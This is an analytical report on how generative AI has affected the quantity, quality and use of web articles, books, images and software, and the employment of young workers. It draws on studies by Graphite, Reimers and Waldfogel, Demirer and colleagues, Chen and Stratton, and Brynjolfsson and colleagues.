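Graphite ran three detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote, and the detectors wrongly flagged 1.4–1.8% of them as AI-written. It then had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.1% and 2% of these on average. Correcting for these errors only lowers the estimated share of AI-written articles from 49.9% to about 49.6%.

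But Graphite tested the detectors only on articles straight from the models, not on AI drafts that a person had rewritten. If the detectors miss one in five AI articles in practice, the true share is about 62%. Some of the levelling-off since 2025 could therefore come from people getting better at disguising AI text. Verdicts on single pages are even less reliable. Two versions of the detector Pangram agreed on 96% of the pages that Pew checked, but most of those pages were human-written and easy to agree on. If both versions flagged about the same number of pages, more than a third of the pages that each one flagged were not flagged by the other.

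Graphite did not measure how many people read the AI articles, but suspects that they get less traffic than human ones. The nearest evidence comes from its earlier work on search results, in which people had written 86% of the articles that ranked high on Google and 82% of those that chatbots cited, according to Particle's *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. AI wrote about half of the articles published online but only about a seventh of the top Google results. Graphite thinks the AI share stopped rising because publishers noticed this.

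### Books on Amazon

Books are better evidence because Amazon publishes indicators of how many people read each one. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that the number of new English-language e-books stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025. Travel books increased about ninefold.

In 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books, the detector Pangram found AI text in almost none of the books released up to 2022. The share rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. Book releases also allow a rough check without a detector, since they have risen from 100,000 to 300,000 a month since 2022. If AI accounts for all of that growth, it had a part in two thirds of the 300,000.

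Reimers and Waldfogel inferred a book's quality from the number of people who had rated it on Amazon, after showing in older data that the number of ratings tracks sales fairly well. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the researchers estimated how many each book would have six years after release, based on how quickly books of different ages gained ratings between February and April 2026. They had to project furthest ahead for books from 2025, which matter most for judging AI. The number of ratings also measures popularity, which is not what most people mean by quality. The paper's current title, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, refers to usage instead.

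AI books had about 61% fewer ratings than human books in the same category and month, and a lower average star rating. The average new book therefore became less popular after 2022.

The number of fairly popular books still rose. If a category grows from 1,000 new titles a month to 3,000, the 500th place in the popularity ranking moves from the middle of the list to the top sixth, so the title in that place can be better than before even if the average title is worse. In the first version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found that titles at a given rank had improved among the top 1,000 monthly releases in each category, but not among the top 100. With newer data, they found no improvement in the top 200.

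Most of the gap between AI and human books comes from who uses AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, against about 10% for established authors, and the less successful established authors used it more. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. This remaining gap also shrank each year, which they attribute to better models rather than to experience, since authors who had already released AI books did not do significantly better with the next one.

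### What the extra books are worth

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. A reader who would have paid $8 for a $3 novel gains $5. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much AI books added to this surplus using a model in which each person either picks the book that suits them best or does something else. More titles raise the chance of a good match, but they add less surplus if readers find books interchangeable.

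When new books are a small part of what people could spend their time on, as they are here, the model reduces to a short formula:

gain in surplus ≈ [1 ÷ (1 − a)]^(1 − λ) − 1

Here a is the AI books' share of all use of that year's new releases, and λ (lambda) measures how interchangeable readers find books, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Reimers and Waldfogel took λ = 0.443 from their earlier research and estimated gains of 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. Working backwards from these gains gives AI books about 1% of the use of new releases in 2023, 6% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, although they made up more than half of the 2025 titles. The estimated gain for 2025 is 9.8% if λ is 0.25 and 3.2% if λ is 0.75.

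The January 2026 version of the paper gave a much larger gain in surplus, a quarter to a half, and that figure is still in circulation. Reimers and Waldfogel reached it by comparing two hypothetical cases, one in which writers had produced every existing book the way they did in 2020–22 and one in which they had done so the way they did in 2023–25. If the number of books had stayed the same, the fall in average quality would have cut surplus by 13%. But releases rose from 3.6 million in the first three years to 6.7 million in the next three, which turned the loss into a gain of 21%. With three times as many books as before, the gain was 53%.

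That comparison credits AI with every change in publishing since 2022, and its results have not been stable. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from May, gives gains of about 5% and 10% for the same two cases. The 7.2% is a simpler estimate of how much less the books of 2025 would be worth to readers without the AI ones. The current abstract describes the gain only as modest.

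Even 7.2% may overstate AI's effect, because some of those authors would have written a book anyway. It also covers only one year's new releases, and people read older books too. The model leaves out the time readers lose sorting through bad books, though star ratings help with that. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) makes the best case for the gain. A lot of what people read, such as most mysteries, is of middling quality, and some of it would probably be better with AI's help. If readers can easily skip the bad books, a wider choice of decent ones gives them some benefit.

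### What happens to other authors

Self-published novels are a good place to look for harm to human writers, because readers of romance or crime fiction often want more books like the ones they have read. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 such novels released since January 2023 and matched them to daily Amazon sales. The sales data came from one of the five largest publishers, and the publishing industry has a stake in the copyright cases against AI companies. None of the books included a statement on whether it contained AI text.

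Novels in which Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated made up 20% of titles but 12% of sales. By the second quarter of 2026, their share of sales had risen to about 20%. One sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000. AI fiction does have readers, even if most of it sells very little.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books dilute the market. Over about three years, the number of novels selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only 9-fold. These figures exaggerate the growth because the sample excludes books released before January 2023, so the number of novels in it would have risen even without AI. Comparing books from different release years by their revenue in the first 90 days is fairer. For novels with no detected AI text, this revenue fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of the eight genres. It rose 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror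 fiction, the genre where AI writing appeared latest and was least common.

This pattern fits dilution, but genres differ in many other ways and a single exception is weak evidence. It is also consistent with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that established authors had released more books since 2024, because authors can write more and earn less from each book. A sale that moves from one novelist to another adds nothing to the economy, although readers may gain from lower prices and more choice.

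These results also depend on the detector's accuracy, so their direction is more reliable than the exact shares. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a test in which Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts, while Graphite's test on web articles found 1.8%. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews, also reports that accuracy varies sharply with how people produced the text.

### Images

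A large stock-image marketplace, which licenses ready-made pictures to businesses and journalists, provides a cleaner test. In December 2022 it began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but it excluded them from some markets, such as pictures containing brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses those markets as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences study. Because sellers labelled the AI images, the study did not need its own detector.

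*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), the Ryan Institute's announcement of a talk by Goldberg, gives their latest estimates. The number of new images rose 136% and total sales rose 82%, so buyers wanted many of the AI images. But sales of non-AI images fell 28%, and the number of artists selling them fell 29%, though some of those who stopped had probably switched to AI. In the 2025 paper, the rises were only 78% and 39%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

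Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the platform charges the same price for every image, so the rise in sales does not mean that they spent 82% more. Some may have used more of their allowance. Goldberg and Lam estimate that the average quality of images rose 10%, partly because weaker artists left. Goldberg told Stanford Graduate School of Business that he wasn't sure whether squeezing out less competitive sellers was a bad thing.

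Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied established artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, who did not use AI as their main tool. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators posted less and received fewer bookmarks from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because image generators were less of a threat to work in which characters and style must stay the same from one picture to the next.

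The gains for artists who take up AI look more like those in the experiments with writers. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, by Zhou and Lee, analysed more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Adopters made twice as many works in the first month, but the increase then settled at about 25%, according to Boston University Digital Business Institute's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024). Viewers' ratings of their work rose by up to 50% over time. Their most novel works became more novel, but their average work became less so. Some of the gains may come from keener artists taking up AI first.

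A follow-up by Zhou, Lee and Gu, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, compared artists who adopted AI with similar artists who did not. At first, a small group of adopters contributed more new ideas than before, but only because they made many more pictures. The share of their pictures that contained something new fell.

### Value that nobody pays for

In the most sceptical reading of these studies, AI has mainly produced content that few people look at, and some of what does sell takes sales from human work. AI accounts for half of all new web articles and more than half of new e-books, but these add little to output if readers mostly choose the rest. Usage figures support this reading for web articles, and did for books until about 2024.

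One argument for a larger gain is that people do buy AI content. AI novels grew from almost none to about a fifth of sales in the self-published genres within about three years, and stock-image buyers took up AI pictures in large numbers. Counts of published work also miss most of the text that AI writes, because someone who asks a chatbot for a packing list or a bedtime story never publishes the answer. If the answer replaces a paid magazine, measured output may fall even though the reader is better off.

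Economists usually estimate the value of such free services by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI at about $97 billion in 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The main AI companies' US revenue from these tools was about $7 billion, and GDP leaves out most of the difference.

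But $97 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and AI's contribution to output would have to be many times larger to match the industrial revolution. The estimate is for 2024, when fewer people used AI and the models were weaker. The value that GDP misses would have to keep growing very quickly for years, as the AI share of book sales has so far, to support the larger claims.

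## From code written to software used

Counts of books and pictures include only finished, published work. Software leaves a fuller record because programmers save nearly every step, from the first change to the version users download. Researchers can use that record to measure how much of the extra code gets through each stage.

### The steps and the tools that reach them

Developers write lines of code in files, save their changes as commits, and submit the commits in pull requests, which a colleague checks and merges into the project's main version. Each project has a repository that stores its code and history. From time to time the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version that people then have to find, install and use.

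Each generation of AI tools has reached further along this chain. Autocomplete only speeds up writing lines of code. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the programmer's own computer, write code and edit many files while she watches. They also make commits and pull requests easier, for example by summarising the changes. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, work on a task alone and return a finished pull request. People still decide which projects to work on, review the pull request and release the result.

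### A hundred thousand developers on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues measured each of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code. They followed people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 or an agent in 2025. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied confidential records of who used its Copilot tools. Users of other agents left public traces, such as the file with a fixed name from which Claude Code reads its instructions, or the label with its own name that Codex puts on its work.

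For each adopter, the researchers looked for a developer who had opened a pull request at the same point one year earlier, had never adopted any of the tools and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding 11 weeks. They went back a year because many developers in 2025 used AI without leaving a public trace, and those who still avoided it might have been unusually inactive. They measured how much each adopter's output rose from their earlier average and subtracted the same change for the matched developer. The table shows the results 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

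| Step | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

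The gains shrink at nearly every step. Commits, the researchers' main measure of programming activity, rose about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with autonomous agents as well. Releases rose only about 30%, a sixth of the 180% rise in commits. The main exception is that autonomous agents raised pull requests more than commits, which makes sense because they produce pull requests directly.

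The last column adds up the gains from the three kinds of tool. For lines of code, 1 + 2.28 + 7.41 + 6.58 = 17.3. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody in the data went from no AI to 17.3 times as much code. The total of 1.3 for releases may be a little low because it leaves out autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Lines of code exaggerate the gain because AI often writes longer code for the same job.

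The percentages also give every developer equal weight. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise in total commits of about 70%, well below the 109% in the table. The weighted figure is the better guide to how much more software a group of programmers produces.

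### Is it the tool or the busy spell?

People often adopt a new tool when they are about to start a big project, so they would write more code even if the tool didn't help. Economists call this activity bias. Matching each adopter with a developer who was active at the same time of year removes some of it. Adopters and their matches also followed similar trends before adoption.

As a further check, the researchers ran the same comparison on two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Adopters of each made many more commits in the first weeks, but most of the rise soon faded. After 21 to 30 weeks, the effect on commits was 14% for GitHub Pro, which could be chance, and 23% for Docker. Even if Docker's whole 23% is activity bias rather than higher productivity, interactive agents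 still raised commits by 86%.

The timing suggests that better models explain more of the growth in the gain than practice does. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain stabilized during the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, that November. Early adopters of autocomplete in 2022 had no new model during the period, and their gain didn't grow.

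The evidence is weaker for the later steps. After developers adopted Docker, lines of code rose by 183%, files by 68%, pull requests by 22% and releases by 12%. These figures are close to those for autocomplete, so activity bias could explain much of autocomplete's apparent effect. Releases rose by 20% with interactive agents, and subtracting Docker's 12% leaves 8 percentage points. That probably understates the agents' effect, because Docker itself may help people release software. The gain also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters but hardly at all among users of Codex or GitHub's interactive agent.

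Demirer and colleagues consider their autocomplete results consistent with Cui and co-authors' randomised trials of the same tool. The match is loose, however, because commits rose more than twice as much on GitHub as in the trials, while pull requests rose less than half as much.

The same doubt applies to the elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The researchers started from the 228% rise in lines from autocomplete and found that an elasticity of 0.25, with a weight of 0.75 on the previous step's output, best reproduced the smaller rises at later steps. But Docker's gains also shrink along the chain, and Docker doesn't write code. The researchers call their model highly stylised and its results suggestive, so 0.25 is better read as a sign that the later steps limit output than as a precise measurement.

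The model is more useful for comparing generations of tools. If interactive agents helped only with writing code, the same two values would predict 58% more files, 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases. The measured increases were 187%, 65% and 20%. Agents seem to have helped with later steps too, which is the study's best evidence that the bottleneck can move.

The researchers list several limits. They could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. They saw only public projects, not software that companies build for themselves. In a check on autonomous agents, public data revealed only 24% of users, though it covered 73% of those users' activity with the agents. Their estimate for releases leaves out everyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, so it misses people who released software for the first time with AI's help.

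The data also exclude services such as Replit and Lovable, which are mainly for people who aren't programmers, so much low-end code goes uncounted. For example, a wedding photographer might have an AI write a script to rename a thousand photos, run it once, and never commit or release it. Nearly all of the gain reaches her because nobody has to review or publish the script, but it doesn't appear in any public record.

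### More apps, no more use

GitHub release counts don't measure whether anyone uses the software, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores. New apps on the Apple App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser add-ons on the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on the Google Play Store had been falling for years, to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and then recovered to about 60,000. There was no clear increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs.

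For the three stores with usage data, the researchers then added up the use each month's new apps received in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on Google's and Chrome's. The total stayed roughly flat on the Apple and Google stores and continued to fall on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome add-ons with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

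The researchers conclude from this that the extra apps brought users little benefit, even by giving them a better choice. The evidence on choice is weak, because a smaller share of a larger number can still be more apps. If the number of new Apple apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings rose by a third. Some people may have switched to an app that suited them better, which total use would not show.

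The flat total makes a large gain unlikely so far, and it has two possible explanations. The extra apps may be poor, because their makers saved time on code but did no more testing or polishing than before. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but compete for the same limited hours people spend on their phones. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations. They also had barely a year of data on agents, and a useful app can take longer than three months to find its users.

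### Inside companies

Most professional programmers write private code for an employer, and a colleague has to approve each change. Chen and Stratton studied this setting with records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covered 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in Jira, a task-tracking program.

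Their comparison of earlier and later adopters assumes that a firm's adoption date didn't depend on how fast it was growing. They argue that this holds because security checks, legal approval and trial runs take much longer at some firms than at others. Assistants, mostly autocomplete and chat tools, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

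The researchers measured finished work by counting the Jira tasks and whole projects that teams completed. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted AI, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance. To check whether teams were completing larger tasks rather than more of them, the researchers predicted from each task's description how long it would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

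They found no significant change in employment either. Their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a serious loss of engineering jobs could have gone unnoticed.

On November 14 they published a revision that changes part of this picture. It covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. The German podcast episode Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) puts the number of developers at 720,542. The programmer and author Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarised the new estimates for coding agents:

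| Measure | Change after firms adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished Jira tasks | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Time from pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Reported bugs per developer | no significant change |

The new middle estimate for finished work, 13.7%, is higher than the 12% that the August version treated as the ceiling. The newer 2026 tools may have had more effect, or the change in the sample may have raised the estimate. Either way, the claim that agents had no measurable effect on finished work no longer looks reliable. About 38% of the rise in pull requests now shows up as finished tasks.

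### Why the results differ so much

The GitHub study found a 741% rise in lines of code with interactive agents, and the company study found 44%. Much of the gap comes from whose output the researchers counted. Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had started using a tool, while Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including engineers who hardly used one. If 40% of a firm's engineers use an agent and each writes 75% more code, the firm's code output rises by only 30%. Chen and Stratton think this probably explains why their estimates are lower than most.

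The programmers were also different. The typical person who adopted an agent on GitHub had been making only two or three public commits a week. Someone who codes occasionally can triple that by having an agent build a few small programs, but a full-time engineer working on her employer's software is far less able to triple her commits this way. Company code also tends to be older and more interconnected, and other people's work depends on it.

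The comparison groups probably also widen the gap between the two results. Some engineers at firms without an official AI tool were using one anyway, which makes the gain at adopting firms look too small. On GitHub, the matched developers come from a year earlier, so the estimated effect of the tool includes anything else that made programmers more productive in 2025, such as better free chatbots.

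The two studies' results are much closer for finished work, with 20% more releases on GitHub and 14% more completed tasks in companies. The closeness is partly luck, because a release and a Jira task are different things. But both studies, with very different samples, suggest that the tools available up to mid-2026 raised finished output much less than they raised the amount of code.

### Review, quality and upkeep

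Much of the extra code seems to get held up in review. According to Woodruff, the revised company study found that changes waited about 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Firms moved people towards reviewing, cutting coding work by an estimated 22.7% and raising review work by 43.4%.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that teams using AI mostly approve code without careful review and release more bugs. He withdrew both claims after reading the study. Bug reports per developer had not risen, which suggests that reviewers were catching the problems and sending the code back. He still cautioned that firms that pay to track their engineers' work are probably more careful than most, and that a count of bug reports may miss serious failures. One engineer interviewed for the study described outages caused by AI-written code, after which the employer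 required a senior colleague to approve all such code.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 GitHub projects before and after agents began contributing, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient in both groups, so this appears to be a general trend. Developers in the projects with agents did somewhat more testing and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer, while their own coding effort stayed about the same.

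This is good evidence against the fear that programmers get lazy once a project starts using an agent, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause of the weaker reviews. Developers in the comparison projects may have privately used AI to write and review code, in which case both groups would have changed together. Longer descriptions are also a doubtful benefit if an AI wrote them and the reviewer has to read them.

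Some problems with poor code appear only later, when somebody has to change it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a 2026 study of open-source projects by He and co-authors, found that the AI code editor Cursor sped up work in the short term but made the code more complex in the long term (cited in Demirer and colleagues). An agent may also duplicate a function the firm already has, leaving programmers with two versions to fix whenever something changes. A report by the software vendor DesignVerse found that unmanaged agents used firms' own code less than 60% of the time on older systems (Constantin, 2026, *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*). A vendor's report is weak evidence for the size of the problem, but the problem fits METR's finding that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about developers' projects.

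Atlassian, the company that makes Jira, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering managers said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. The tools improved over that year, so worse tools can't explain the fall. Developers may now count the time they spend checking, or their estimates a year ago may have been too high. METR's first trial, in which developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, gives reason to suspect the earlier estimates were too high.

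Counts of output can also miss benefits. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, studied 5,346 GitHub developers who began using Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages each developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Developers who had used few languages before started using two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists. A developer who knows only Python can now deliver a phone app by directing an agent, which matters a great deal if the app was the only missing part of a larger project.

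About two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers excluded commits that Claude had helped to write. But a developer may install Claude Code because she has already decided to start something in an unfamiliar language, so the researchers describe the result as an association, not a proven effect. She also can't easily check code in a language she can't read, which may leave more of the checking to reviewers.

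### A lasting bottleneck or a delay

These findings could mean that people will keep limiting software output however fast AI writes code. Reviewing depends on knowing the system, and in the revised company study people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. A firm can't gain that knowledge quickly by hiring. Automatic review hasn't removed the problem either, since 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools and people still did most of the reviewing.

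The other way is to treat the small gains as a delay while tools and firms catch up. Interactive agents raised releases by about twice as much as autocomplete did, and Claude Code's effect on commits grew when its model improved. Demirer leans towards this view. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Eastwood reports Demirer's opinion that the bottlenecks come from ways of working that firms designed before AI. Demirer suggests that firms use smaller teams and move people from writing code to merging, releasing and maintaining it. Labour has already shifted towards reviewing, which suggests that firms have started to adapt.

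He adds, however, that AI tools can clear a bottleneck as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge, and reviewing a company's main software depends on both. The delay should therefore end soonest for simple, self-contained programs, where tests can show whether the code works and little else depends on it. For large old systems, it will last until an agent can learn how the system works about as well as the people who maintain it. Models are improving quickly at long programming tasks, so this could happen within a few years, but the evidence up to August 2026 doesn't show it yet.

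In the November revision, Chen and Stratton simulated five more years of progress under both readings. If reviewing continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031, or roughly 10% a year, and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%, or roughly 35% a year. Since software is about 2% of US GDP, even the faster case would add only about 0.7 percentage points a year to economic growth, unless cheap software also speeds up the rest of the economy.

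Woodruff worries about what managers will do with the larger number. They can speed up reviewing with smaller changes and better tests, or let one model approve another's work and stop checking it. Both cut the time to approval, but the extra faults from the second approach may take months to appear. Bug reports and outages will therefore be better evidence than review times of whether the bottleneck has gone.

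Faster code review also wouldn't guarantee that people use all the extra software. A business with a long list of wanted features can use much more code as soon as its engineers can approve it. In the app stores, total use stayed flat while the number of new apps rose, so there is less reason to expect unmet demand there.

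## Employment and pay of writers, translators and programmers

Chen and Stratton found no measurable staff cuts at firms that adopted coding agents, but their data could not rule out the loss of one engineering job in eight. Firms can also save labour by hiring fewer beginners. To detect this, researchers need records that cover many employers and include each worker's age and occupation. Since 2025, the argument over AI and jobs has centred on one such set of records, from the American payroll company ADP.

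### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, all full-time employees of firms that stayed with ADP throughout. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups, using the ratings by Eloundou's team that Acemoglu also used.

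Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

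Most of the shortfall came from reduced hiring, and young people in jobs exposed to AI did not leave or lose them more often than before. Amodei warned that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear by 2030 at the latest. If the shortfall kept growing by about four points a year, it would reach roughly 35% by then. This comparison assumes that AI caused the whole shortfall.

The best evidence that AI caused some of the slower job growth among young workers comes from data on how people use Claude, which Anthropic sorts into automation and augmentation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 points less job growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, after allowing for overall AI use. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Augmentation had no clear link with young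 people's jobs and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

Novices gained most from AI in many of the experiments, yet they are the ones losing out. One explanation is that AI supplies what beginners learn from textbooks and manuals, so employers who can get this from a chatbot need beginners less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by having an AI model score 7,514 job titles on how much each job depends on written knowledge and how much on practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that depend on written knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that depend on practice. But the link for young workers is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, so it may only reflect weak demand for graduates.

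### Comparing workers inside the same firm

Young programmers may work for firms that have cut back for reasons unrelated to AI, such as start-ups that ran short of money. To deal with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared groups of young workers within each firm:

log(expected employment) = firm-and-month effect + firm-and-group effect + γ

The firm-and-month effect captures anything that changes a firm's employment of young people in general that month, and the firm-and-group effect captures the firm's usual mix of jobs. The remaining term, γ (gamma), measures how much more employment fell in an exposed group than in the least exposed group at the same firm. For example, if a struggling bank employs 10% fewer young cleaners and 16% fewer young analysts, the method attributes the 10% fall to the bank's own trouble and counts only the further fall among analysts, which is 1 − 0.84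 ÷ 0.90, or about 7%.

By June 2026 the gap inside firms was about 7% for the most exposed group and 11% for the next, and neither is likely to be due to chance. Both figures are much smaller than the 16% that *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported in November 2025. The economists have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in occupation codes that were missing for about 30% of the sample. Under the stricter sample rules they used in August 2025, the gap for the most exposed group is now 5%, down from 11%, and could be due to chance.

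They now lead with the 19% because it needs no modelling choices. But it does not account for firms in trouble, so it is better read as an upper figure. The within-firm comparison may give too low a figure, because it misses cases where AI leads a firm to hire fewer young people for every kind of job.

The result also depends on which other factors the comparison takes into account. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms with records going back to 2018.

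| What the comparison allows for | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9, borderline significance |
| All three | 8, could be chance |

Controlling for education changes the estimate the most, but it is unclear how to interpret that change. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or if demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the smaller estimate, which controls for education, is better. But if AI hurts graduates because it replaces what they learned at university, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

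ADP's clients aren't a random sample of employers. In the Census Bureau's large household survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 points, which could be due to chance, compared with 13 points in ADP's payroll data. The two sources give similar figures, 21 and 23 points, for professional services, information and finance, where many writers and programmers work. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration. The payroll figures are probably about right for the occupations covered here, but they overstate the change in the economy as a whole.

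In the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call the patterns they report descriptive and say that no single study can settle the question.

### Users and non-users in Denmark

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Denmark, where the government keeps monthly records of everyone's earnings and working hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links these records, up to December 2024, to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing, journalism, software development and teaching. It uses difference-in-differences to compare workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not.

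Most employers in these occupations had started using chatbots, and workers said they were more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same for heavy users, early adopters, workplaces that had invested substantially and early-career jobs.

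Employers created new tasks, such as checking AI output and fitting AI into existing systems. Humlum and Vestergaard found that some workers who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations where the tools are more useful, but too few did so to raise average earnings.

The Danish and American results differ partly because they cover different periods. The Danish records end before coding agents spread, and the American payroll records run 18 months longer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures monthly, notes that with the fullest set of controls the American declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier declines probably had other causes. The two studies therefore share at most a year in which the American declines were statistically significant.

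The Danish and American studies also measure different things. The Danish comparison of pay between workers who use chatbots and those who don't includes only people with jobs, so it can't detect graduates whom nobody hired. American employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people and left base pay alone, and the Danish comparison of workers would miss a change like that. The Danish comparison of workplaces should detect some of it, but found no effect on early-career jobs.

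The two studies probably still conflict because their methods differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed with unexposed occupations in the United States, whether or not a given employer uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard compare Danish employers and workers who use AI with those who don't. If every employer hires fewer juniors because all of them expect AI to do junior work soon, the Danish comparison misses the effect. The American comparison wrongly attributes a decline in office jobs to AI if something else caused it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says research on the demand for labour is still inconclusive partly because it relies on rankings of occupations. Denmark also has a much smaller technology industry than the United States, so it had less of a hiring boom to reverse.

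### Why the national totals hardly move

An October 14, 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either. In November, staff economists at the US central bank similarly judged the effects on the labour market so far small and somewhat mixed (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). They saw some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later.

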